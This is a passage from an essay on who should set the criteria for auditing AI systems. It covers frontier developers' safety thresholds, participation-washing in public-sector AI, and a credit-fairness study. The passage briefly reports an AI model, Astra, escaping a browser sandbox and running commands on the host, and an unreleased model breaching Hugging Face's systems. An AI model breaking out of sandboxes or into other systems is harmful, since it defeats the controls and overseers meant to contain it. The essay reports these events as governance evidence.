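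The duty also does not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported both dates in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards were late. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC has been drafting prEN 18228 for Article 9, separate from the quality-management standard already in force. The committee could not simply adopt the existing international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, because it covers risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act covers risks to people.

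### People who are not in the room

Rare and severe failures are the hardest case for negotiation. If a chatbot's advice seriously harms one user in 10,000, a random group of 72 users, as many as the city's circles would seat, has about a 0.7% chance of including a victim. The group could not learn much from ordinary experience either, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

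An evaluator can search for past victims, for example in appeal files, but this doesn't help with a disaster that hasn't happened yet. For such cases, developers of the most capable models set their own fixed safety limits, called capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous a model could do, and the developer says in advance what precautions it will take once a model can do it.

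Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This threshold is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also sets capability levels for severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

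OpenAI has now had to apply the higher level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level. It then began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Among other things, Astra had attacked a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer.

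OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It did so without potential victims of cyberattacks having to take part in a negotiation, which is evidence for fixed limits. But the limit was less definite than it looks. It referred to "many" systems without giving a number, and OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk sufficiently. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, up from 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it named no refusal rate that would have stopped the release.

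People who can't take part in the negotiations need someone to represent them, but that doesn't make the developer the right choice. The developer profits from the release, and those people are absent from its meetings too.

### An auditor with something to point to

Defenders of fixed criteria also argue that a standard neither side wrote for the audit gives the auditor some protection. If the parties have just negotiated the standard and one of them is paying her, she has nothing outside the negotiation to appeal to when she fails the system.

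A recent dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research suggests that who writes the criteria may matter less than this argument assumes. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Progress compounds, so if the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the pace.

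METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic had applied this threshold to its models as of 15 July 2026. Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

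Anthropic wrote this standard alone, but METR could still dispute the result because the definition was public and contained a number. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for worrying acceleration, METR would have had nothing to calculate. Anthropic still had a good deal of control. It decided what data METR saw and could redact non-public information from METR's post, although METR kept the right to disclose whether anything had been redacted.

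Anthropic's next step was harder to check. On 10 November, in a filing for its public share offering, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The definition allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The wording is sensible because the research behind a trend is already over by the time the trend shows up in test results. But Zinner points out that the public has not seen enough of the forecasts to assess the decision. An auditor's independence seems to depend on having a written criterion and the data to apply it. Negotiating parties could supply both if they signed before testing began. New York, by contrast, had an independent standard, but its enforcer missed most of the problems.

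### Fitting the criteria to the results

The two neighbourhoods from the invented benefits example show how easily an operator who sees the results first could choose a criterion that the software passes. An auditor could treat not being flagged for investigation as the favourable outcome and apply the four-fifths ratio. The software leaves 60% of claims unflagged in the first neighbourhood and 45% in the second, so the ratio is 0.75, a fail. If she counts only wrongly flagged claims against the software, the figures are 76% and 85%, and the ratio is 0.89, a pass. If she looks only at claims that were in order, the software leaves 70% unflagged in both neighbourhoods, and the ratio is 1, also a pass.

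An audit can produce a misleadingly good result without bad faith. If an auditor tries ten unrelated metrics, each with a one-in-twenty chance of making the system look good by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

I find no good answer to this argument when the parties choose the criteria after seeing the results, but it does not apply when they finish negotiating before the test.

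The objection about timing is strong against Guba and Lincoln's own version, which introduces metrics midway and keeps changing the design, but weak against negotiation in general. *Article 9* addresses the timing by requiring metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance, though a provider can still choose ones that are easy to meet.

Developers of frontier models have changed their standards shortly before applying them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It said the relevant weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal one. That reasoning may well be sound, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic reached it before or after choosing the release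 date.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date that METR examined. Under the new version, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later it declared the revised threshold met, so if it had made the change to avoid crossing the threshold, the change failed.

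Fixing a test too early also has drawbacks. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, because they might miss emerging risks or raise the alarm too soon. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. It changed the test but kept the same threshold, which is probably the most anyone can ask when models improve this quickly.

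### Somebody chose the fixed thresholds too

The main reply to all five arguments is that fixed thresholds were negotiated too. Dan Biddle, who has written a guide to employment testing, traces the four-fifths ratio to a panel of 32 professionals that California's fair employment commission assembled in 1971. Some wanted 70% and others 90%, and they settled on 80%. Job applicants did not take part in the negotiation. The federal agencies later adopted the number. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, so an employer now has less reason to fear a low ratio.

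Lawmakers consulted more widely. New York's City Council passed the hiring law in 2021, and the city's consumer and worker department wrote the detailed calculation after public hearings. Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission received 1,215 responses to its consultation on AI, including 352 from businesses and their associations and 160 from civil society.

The frontier developers wrote their own limits, and they describe a narrower circle of advisers.

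| Developer | Who oversees or changes the framework | Whom it consults | A recent revision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust | In May 2026, a new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
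| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees it and makes recommendations | Experts inside and outside the company | In April 2025, a reduction to two capability levels | To tie each level to specific commitments |
| Google DeepMind | The company, largely by internal judgment | The wider discussion of such frameworks | In September 2025, sharper definitions of its critical levels | To single out the threats that need the strictest governance |

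Some revisions reflect better knowledge of the risks. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added what it calls Tracked Capability Levels to its framework in certain domains, according to an update to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin and external accountability as limited. OpenAI had to revise its framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way.

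Competition explains other changes, and these most damage the case for fixed limits. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead. OpenAI added a clause in 2025 about rivals that release high-risk systems. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies.

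These limits matter beyond the companies that wrote them because, according to GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But the laws don't copy the frameworks exactly. OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal requirements, that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, so an auditor could hold one model to two sets of definitions.

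Defenders of fixed criteria can accept nearly all of this. Their position requires only that a limit stay fixed during an audit, and it allows later changes, preferably published with reasons rather than conceded quietly in a meeting. Anthropic's changelog meets that standard. But a developer that may loosen its own limit before the next audit is only partly bound by it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all 12 developers it covers have provisions for updating their policies, and that eight have conditions for halting development plans.

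The arguments for fixing criteria mostly concern when people choose them and who can change them afterwards, and much less who should choose them. If claimants and caseworkers set a threshold in March and could not change it before a tester applied it in June, the result would be no easier to manipulate than one based on a standards committee's threshold. The case for an outside authority is stronger for catastrophic risks, where the victims have no part in the process, but at present the developer usually sets the criteria.

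## The case that negotiation without power serves the operator

Supporters of negotiation and defenders of fixed criteria disagree about who should choose a criterion, but both assume that the operator will have to abide by it. Other critics doubt that it will. Suppose the city holds six public meetings about its benefits chatbot. City staff decide whom to invite, put the chatbot's wording on the agenda but leave out the closure of the advice desk, and write the minutes. When a claimant asks the city to reopen the desk, the staff record her request under "concerns about access". The city rewrites the chatbot's greeting, changes nothing else, and tells the council that it built the chatbot with the community.

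Critics think such meetings can leave claimants worse off than no meetings, because claimants can no longer complain that the city never asked them. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, describes how "We consulted the community" becomes a justification for deploying a system, even if the community has no authority over what happens to the system next.

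### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

The complaint that participation without power serves those in charge is older than AI. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) used examples from American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes to sort citizen participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the outcome. She classed the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because citizens may listen, speak and advise, but officials still decide. Citizens have real power only at the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

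Guba and Lincoln's negotiation seems to belong on the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder, where citizens can bargain with those in power. But if the operator can ignore the result, the negotiation drops to placation, however well the evaluator runs it. Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

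Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) brought the complaint to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warning against "participation-washing". They noted that when cities require participation workshops before granting a permit, the workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what people tell them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) apply the term in *Power to the People?* to efforts that use participants' voices to reach a predetermined aim. They trace the tactic to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate.

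### How often AI projects share decisions

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research articles about AI projects that used participatory methods.

| What the projects did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants influence the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
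| Let participants rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Had project leaders choose most of the participants | 74 |
| Involved community members throughout the project | 3 |

A decision threshold here is the score above which a model flags a case, not the pass mark in an audit, but whoever sets it also decides how many people the system will wrongly flag. Participants had a say in the threshold, or in some other part of the model, in only one in ten of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The review found no project in which participants had a say in whether to use AI, but it covered only AI projects, so it would probably have missed any where participants had persuaded the organisers not to use it. However, Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, who reported that their organisations often let them discuss how to deploy a system but not whether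 to deploy it.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) applied a version of Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most of it informs or consults people, and that many papers are too vague to show how much power anyone had. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) examined 26 articles concerned with social justice, where one might expect the most power-sharing. They classed ten as mainly exchanging information with participants and four as truly symmetrical partnerships. Two articles are in both groups, which suggests that power is hard to judge from a published account.

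*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) shows that some participatory AI projects share power, but not how common this is. Its atlas of 131 projects contains 39 led by communities and only six public consultations, which seems to contradict the argument so far. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Even in this favourable sample, only six projects were participatory audits.

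### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

Surveys can show that projects rarely share power, but they can't explain why this continues after decades of criticism. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, blame the way agencies keep records. An agency can account only for what it has written down, and it usually chooses the categories for its records before it hears from anyone. Attendance figures and comments on features fit those categories, but a demand not to deploy the system doesn't. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, borrowing from the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify the societies they govern.

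The two researchers analysed 22 documents from three American cases: a child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, facial recognition in Detroit, and a surveillance ordinance in Oakland, California. The documents include contracts, evaluations, policies, ordinances and meeting records. Each researcher coded every document under five categories. They illustrate the categories with a passage from Allegheny County's published FAQ, in which the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project.

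| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether the document quotes people, paraphrases them, counts them or leaves them out | The county speaks, and no family does |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed | "Priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | The reasons for the agency's decisions | None here; elsewhere, accuracy and predictive validity |
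| Structural position | Where community input appears | In a prominent place |
| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that the document omits | Anything that people said in the meetings |

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool scores a family when someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk. The county commissioned an ethical review and later evaluations, and regarded the process as a model of responsible governance.

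An operator can capture a negotiation by letting professionals stand in for the people affected. The "community" at the Allegheny meetings consisted of caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that showed families with a score taking part. Some of these professionals may have spoken up for families, but their jobs and grants depended on the child-welfare system. A negotiation could go wrong in the same way if the operator picked the representatives of people who can't take part themselves.

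An operator can also limit the discussion to design details. At the Allegheny meetings, presenters assured people that the tool used only data the county already held. In 2019, Brown and colleagues published research with affected families that recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign that parents are dangerous. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection, even to reject it. The ethical reviewers asked how accurate the tool was, and found it hard to think of an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool.

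Arnstein describes an earlier example, in which surveys in the 1960s found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their neighbourhoods. Most answered without knowing what else was on offer, and they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Claimants who may choose only between two error rates can likewise give sincere but misleading answers.

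Pandey and Saxena seem to overstate their case when they argue that the official categories cannot accommodate objections like the one about poverty. An auditor could remove the poverty indicators from the tool, score the same families again and count how many fall below the level that prompts an investigation. The families could then argue about how large a difference is acceptable, or insist that the county never use such indicators. The county could have turned their objection into a criterion, but it did not have to, and nobody in the meetings had much reason to do so.

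### Detroit's facial recognition

In 2017, Detroit's police began adding facial recognition to their camera programme, Project Green Light. They signed the contract without public input or the city council's approval. Before the council voted on extending the contract on 29 September 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups had campaigned against the technology at repeated hearings.

The activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime "want any and all tools that are possibly available". The council extended the contract. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, the council treated Petty's accusation of wrongdoing as one preference among others. Officials can outweigh a preference by finding enough people who want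 something else, but they have to answer an accusation, even if only to say that it is false.

The same thing can happen in an audit when someone sorts comments into categories for a report. If 40 residents want a quicker chatbot and one says it wrongly told her she had no right to housing benefit, a summary showing 40 comments about speed and one about accuracy would be correct but useless, because it would hide how serious her complaint is.

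But Tate was also talking about crime victims, who are stakeholders too, and a councillor who gives their wishes more weight has not necessarily ignored Petty. The evidence can't settle this, because Pandey and Saxena relied on a radio station's report of the meeting, not the council's minutes.

The campaign did win a law, Detroit's 2021 ordinance on community input, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. However, the ordinance exempts "exigent circumstances" and lets the police define them. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope", since the council could approve repeated extensions in closed session. Pandey and Saxena report a similar clause in Oakland's ordinance. Such exceptions are an especially tempting route of capture because the operator can accept a strict rule in public and escape it later. A benefits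 office might agree to wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest claimants "except during periods of elevated fraud", and then declare such a period every winter.

The operator can also outlast its critics, because city officials are paid to attend meetings and residents usually aren't. After years of organising, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that surveys about her problems never led to anything, "except the surveyor gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done". Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, Pandey and Saxena also argue that people who speak repeatedly without getting a real response lose some of their capacity for political action. This is plausible, but one activist's statement is weak evidence for a psychological claim, and their study includes no interviews. The point about unpaid time is better supported. It counts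 especially against Guba and Lincoln's method, because its repeated circles would take far more time than a council hearing.

### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Oakland gives residents more power than the other two places. After a campaign against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council must approve any new surveillance technology before the city acquires it, and must first consider the commission's recommendation. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the city will protect civil rights. It can't lawfully approve a system without this consultation, whereas Allegheny County ran its own consultation and then described it.

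Pandey and Saxena call Oakland's arrangement a partial escape from the trap and attribute it to four conditions. The city wrote the power to refuse into law before any particular consultation began, the reviewing body sits outside the police department, the department has to justify the technology, and it has to report every year. All four exist because residents organised politically, and a workshop could not have done that for them.

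Even so, the commission depended on the city for information. In 2021 the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, accusing the police and the City Attorney's Office of breaking the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to pursue such requests. Dependence on the operator for data and money may be the hardest form of capture to prevent, because it doesn't require anyone to rig a meeting. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* names access to independent information as one of three conditions for holding AI companies to account, along with separated powers and the ability to organise. Money creates similar problems. Some of the practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed had been pressured to include a project's sponsors among its stakeholders.

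A more recent dispute, which Pandey and Saxena do not cover, shows how little the commission can do on its own. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a police plan to use 290 Flock Safety cameras that read number plates, according to Piedmont Exedra. The council approved the plan 7–1 in December (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). Two commissioners had resigned in November, frustrated that elected officials kept pursuing surveillance despite the commission's concerns, according to Hoodline (2025).

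By Arnstein's definition, a body that advises while others decide is placation. In Oakland, only the council can refuse a technology. Still, the objections led council members to add limits on sharing data with agencies outside California and a schedule of five independent audits over two years. Detroit's police faced nothing like this when they signed their contract in 2017. Oakland had still not executed the Flock contract in August 2026, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), though there is no sign that the commission caused the delay.

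The dispute also shows the drawback of having the power to refuse without a testable criterion. The police credited the cameras with 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data against immigrants. The ordinance requires benefits to outweigh costs but doesn't say how to measure either, so no number of arrests or data leaks would have obliged the council to vote differently.

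### What 22 documents can show

An analysis of documents is good evidence of what an institution put on record, but much weaker evidence of who influenced its decisions. If the county's records never mention families as participants, anyone relying on those records will not learn what families thought. An official may have dropped a feature after a painful conversation that nobody wrote down, or may have read every objection and ignored them all.

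The Allegheny case has a particular weakness. Pandey and Saxena meant to compare the official documents in each case with one the community had produced, but they list no such document for Allegheny and take the objection about poverty from Brown and colleagues' study instead. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also the lead author of the report on how the tool was developed. So the objection did reach someone who had worked on the tool, but the documents can't show what she did with it.

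The three cases also can't show how common capture is, because Pandey and Saxena chose them for their differences and all three are American places with organised opposition. They settled their disagreements by discussion and published no measure of how often they had agreed. They acknowledge that other coders should test the categories on more documents.

They do say that a single case would prove them wrong, one in which a well-designed participatory method made a public body genuinely accountable to a community for a deployed AI system without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. The test is fair in principle, but "genuinely" is very open to interpretation. They also treat Oakland's partial success as a sign that the trap has moved elsewhere, and predict that better records will only filter objections more finely. If failure and improvement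 both support the theory, it is hard to see what a city could do that would count against it.

A stricter test would specify the outcome in advance, such as an agency withdrawing a system or changing its threshold because affected people objected, even though no law required it to. The logistics company that turned down better-performing algorithms for its drivers' sake would not qualify, because it is a private business. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023) cites evidence from several fields that public participation, done well, can improve a project or lead to its rejection. A counterexample in AI would therefore not be surprising. Possible places to look include Amsterdam, where a Participation Council spoke for benefit claimants, and pilots that companies and cities have run.

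### Why some critics want refusal first

Some critics conclude that people need the right to refuse a system before they discuss criteria for it, partly because helping to set a criterion implies accepting the system once it meets that criterion. Petty, for example, opposed any police use of facial recognition in Detroit. If she had helped to choose an acceptable rate of false matches, she would have accepted that the police could use it once they met that rate.

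The other part is about bargaining, and it applies even to people who would accept a good enough system. Suppose the invented benefits software wrongly flags 30% of valid claims, while caseworkers without it would wrongly flag 10%. If the city will run the software whether or not the talks succeed, claimants gain from any limit below 30%, so the city can offer 29% and call it a compromise. If the city must switch the software off when the talks fail, the same claimants, in the same meetings with the same evaluator, can hold out for a limit below 10%.

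Participatory design began with this kind of leverage. Pandey and Saxena recall that workers in Scandinavia's UTOPIA project helped design technology for their workplaces, backed by a legal agreement with trade unions. Pandey and Saxena want public agencies to bear the burden of proof, publish demands not to deploy a system, pay for independent reviewers, and lose the right to use a system if they fail an annual review. Birhane and colleagues add that declining to take part can be a form of participation, so an operator should not treat absence as consent.

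The bargaining argument is convincing, but someone has to hold the right to refuse. At the Oakland hearing, which drew 145 speakers, a Vietnamese immigrant argued that the cameras protected immigrant businesses, while another resident said that people should not fear driving to work, church or school. Neither could speak for the whole community, and giving one side a veto would have overruled the other. Birhane and colleagues themselves argue that participation can't replace democratic institutions on matters such as law enforcement. When an elected council publicly overrules an advisory commission, the decision may be wrong but is not clearly capture, a defence that isn't available to a company that overrules its users.

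Refusal doesn't make criteria unnecessary either. An agency can't meet its burden of proof until someone says what would count as proof, and an annual review needs something to measure. The critics are right that, before bargaining starts, the parties must settle what happens if the talks fail. They can then discuss criteria without conceding that the system should run.

### Whether open challenge would expose the favouritism

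Followers of Guba and Lincoln can reply that their method guards against a rigged consultation. The evaluator can see the records and must seek out people the system has harmed, and the groups keep challenging one another's accounts. If an operator favoured its own side, the other participants would have good reason to notice.

This reply is strongest in the Allegheny case. An evaluator required to look for victims would have approached families the county had investigated, who could have raised the objection about poverty before the ethical review ended. The county could still have kept the tool, but it could not have claimed that a judge and some service providers represented the community.

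In Detroit, critics had already exposed the favouritism and openly challenged the technology for years, but the council still extended the contract. Their campaign did lead to an ordinance, which suggests that exposure can work when people also organise, but the police ended up with the power to define the exceptions.

Oakland is the most difficult case for the constructivist reply. A law backed the commission's requests for documents, but the dispute over them still went to court. An evaluator who is paid by the city and whose access depends on a contract with it would be in a weaker position. She could strengthen her position by adding a contract term that requires the city to suspend the chatbot if it fails the agreed criterion and lets claimants enforce that requirement in court.

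## Can people without AI training write criteria an auditor can test?

A contract that makes the city suspend its chatbot after a failed test protects claimants only if their criterion is precise enough to test. No auditor could test "The chatbot should treat people decently". Sceptics can reasonably expect claimants to write criteria that vague, leaving experts to choose the concept, the metric and the threshold as before. Several 2026 studies give some idea of how far people without AI training can get and how much help they need.

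### Eighteen people and a credit model

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test, a credit-rating study with 18 people. Twelve of them had previously had a loan approved, but the model in the study had never rated any of them. The model learned from German loan records containing 20 facts about each applicant, such as savings, job, age and whether they had a registered telephone. It gave each fact a weight, added up the results and rated the applicant's credit as good or bad, and it was right 76% of the time.

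Each participant spent about 95 minutes in an individual session. The researchers showed sample applicants, explained the 20 facts and the weight the model gave to each, and pointed out which characteristics the law protects. They asked what fairness meant to the participant before showing cards that explained eight standard fairness metrics, which they said were only examples.

The participant then built a criterion on screen by picking a metric from the cards, joining several metrics, assembling a new formula from menus, or setting rules for how the model could use each fact. If the software didn't support an idea, the participant described or sketched it and the researchers wrote the code on the spot. Each participant produced one to five criteria.

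| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One ready-made metric | 15 | Creditworthy unskilled workers are as likely to get a good rating as other creditworthy applicants |
| Several ready-made metrics joined by "and" | 8 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and women and men get good ratings at the same rate |
| A new formula for the results | 6 | The model gives few creditworthy applicants a bad rating |
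| A rule about how the model decides | 18 | The model may not learn from gender, foreign-worker status or telephone |
| Total | 47 | |

Of the 47 criteria, 32 went beyond a single ready-made metric, but that count overstates how inventive they were. Eight of the 32 combined metrics from the cards. Three of the six new formulas measured the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model rated as bad. One card already showed how to compare groups by the share of creditworthy applicants rated as good, which gives the same information because the two shares add up to 100%.

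An auditor doesn't need novelty, however. The participants were also more original in choosing whom to protect than in their mathematics. They applied only two of the 15 ready-made metrics to legally protected characteristics, one to age and one to gender. They applied the other 13 to facts such as having an unskilled job. Some participants wanted to protect applicants with more than two dependants. One protected people over 65 as well as those under 25, although standard analyses of credit usually protect only the young. An expert working from the usual list would have missed most of these groups.

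### One criterion, from plain words to formula

A 26-year-old woman who worked in education, P6 in the study, worried that past discrimination would leave "a built-in bias against women" in the model. She didn't mind if the model knew an applicant's gender. Her test was whether two applicants who differed only in gender would get the same rating.

One of the cards, counterfactual fairness, fits this idea. The auditor takes each applicant's record, changes only the gender, runs the model again and counts how often the rating stays the same:

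(1/N) × Σ 1{rating(X, female) = rating(X, male)}

N is the number of applicants, and X is everything in a record except gender. The part beginning 1{ equals 1 when the two ratings match and 0 when they differ. The formula gives the share of applicants whose rating would stay the same if the gender in their record were changed, and the ideal result is 100%.

P6 then added a second metric, demographic parity, which requires women and men to get good ratings at the same rate:

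P(good rating | woman) = P(good rating | man)

She joined the two with "and" because she thought a totally fair model should satisfy every condition. She said she would like to choose zero for the thresholds, but doubted this was realistic.

Suppose an auditor applies her criterion to 80 women and 120 men. Changing the gender alters six of the 200 ratings, so 97% stay the same, 3 percentage points short of the ideal. The model rates 48 of the women (60%) and 90 of the men (75%) as good, a gap of 15 points. With a threshold of zero, the model fails both halves of the criterion. With a threshold of 5 points, it passes the first half but fails the second, so it fails overall. With a threshold of 20 points, it passes both.

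Most thresholds in the study fell between 0 and 20%, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that people expected a lot of the model. A threshold of zero is strict, but 20% can be lenient. If it means a gap of 20 percentage points, a model that gives good ratings to 60% of men and 42% of women passes. The ratio between those rates is 0.7, below the 0.8 minimum of the four-fifths test. People setting a threshold probably need to see a few examples like this before they can tell how much it would allow.

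Sixteen of the 18 participants used a single cut-off. One of the other two called the model fair if it met at least 80% of her conditions and partially fair if it met 70 to 79%. An auditor can test two cut-offs as easily as one, but the parties would also have to decide what a lender must do about a partially fair model.

### What leaving gender out achieves

The most common kind of rule, and the simplest, barred the model from learning from certain facts. Nine participants wrote ten such criteria. One participant, P12, expected the model to base its decision on her savings and salary instead of her gender, telephone or reason for borrowing.

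Even if a rule bars a model from using gender, other facts can stand in for it. Suppose a model gives a good rating to anyone who has held the same job for over a year, and that 80 of 100 men but only 40 of 100 women have done so. The lender deletes gender from the records and retrains the model, and every rating stays the same. The model satisfies the rule, but men still get good ratings twice as often as women.

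The first half of P6's criterion would also miss this, because changing "female" to "male" in a record doesn't change how long the person has held her job. The two rates differ by 40 points, so the second half would catch it. Her criterion is therefore much harder to satisfy by accident than a ban on using gender.

A ban on using gender as an input stops the model from lowering a woman's rating simply because she is a woman, and an auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs. For someone who objects to a lender judging her by her gender at all, that may be all she wants from the ban, whatever happens to average ratings. But a ban doesn't guarantee women better ratings. If women who have recently changed jobs repay more reliably than men who have, a model without gender as an input will underrate those women.

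Deleting gender from the records also makes the problem harder to find, because an auditor then can't compare women with men. One participant, P1, came close to this point unprompted when she asked why anyone would collect gender, then added that there might be statistical reasons to want it afterwards. A lender could withhold gender from the model and still give it to the auditor.

Some participants themselves removed facts that can stand in for traits such as race. Luo and colleagues note that foreign-worker status can indirectly reveal race, and participants who barred it may have had that in mind. Someone could check each of 20 facts for links to gender or race, but nobody could check thousands by hand, so measuring the results for each group would then be more practical.

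### Eighteen answers and no agreement

Participants worked alone and didn't have to compromise, so some of the 47 criteria contradict one another. P4 wanted credit history to count less than savings, while P16 wanted it to count most. P16 also wanted age to have no influence, but P12 could understand a bank treating some age groups as riskier. P9 thought business loans should get priority over loans for a television, but P12 thought the purpose of the loan should not matter.

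No one represented the lender either. A bank would have asked how many bad loans it must accept in return for equal rates. The study shows that individuals can write testable criteria, which Guba and Lincoln's method requires, but it can't show how much of those criteria would remain after a negotiation.

Thirteen participants thought about which biases other people might face, and only five reasoned from disadvantages of their own, such as a past rejection as an immigrant. This is encouraging for negotiation, although it is easier for people to consider others' interests when the model will never rate them.

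### Noticing harm and giving it priority

A criterion can't protect a group that nobody thought of. In a much larger study, *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to assess descriptions of 13 public-sector AI systems, ranging from software that detects immigration fraud to software that balances solar and wind power. Each person assessed up to three systems, saying how risky a mistake would be, which groups it might harm and which group the designers should put first. Participants didn't write metrics or thresholds, so the study covers only the judgments that criteria could be based on.

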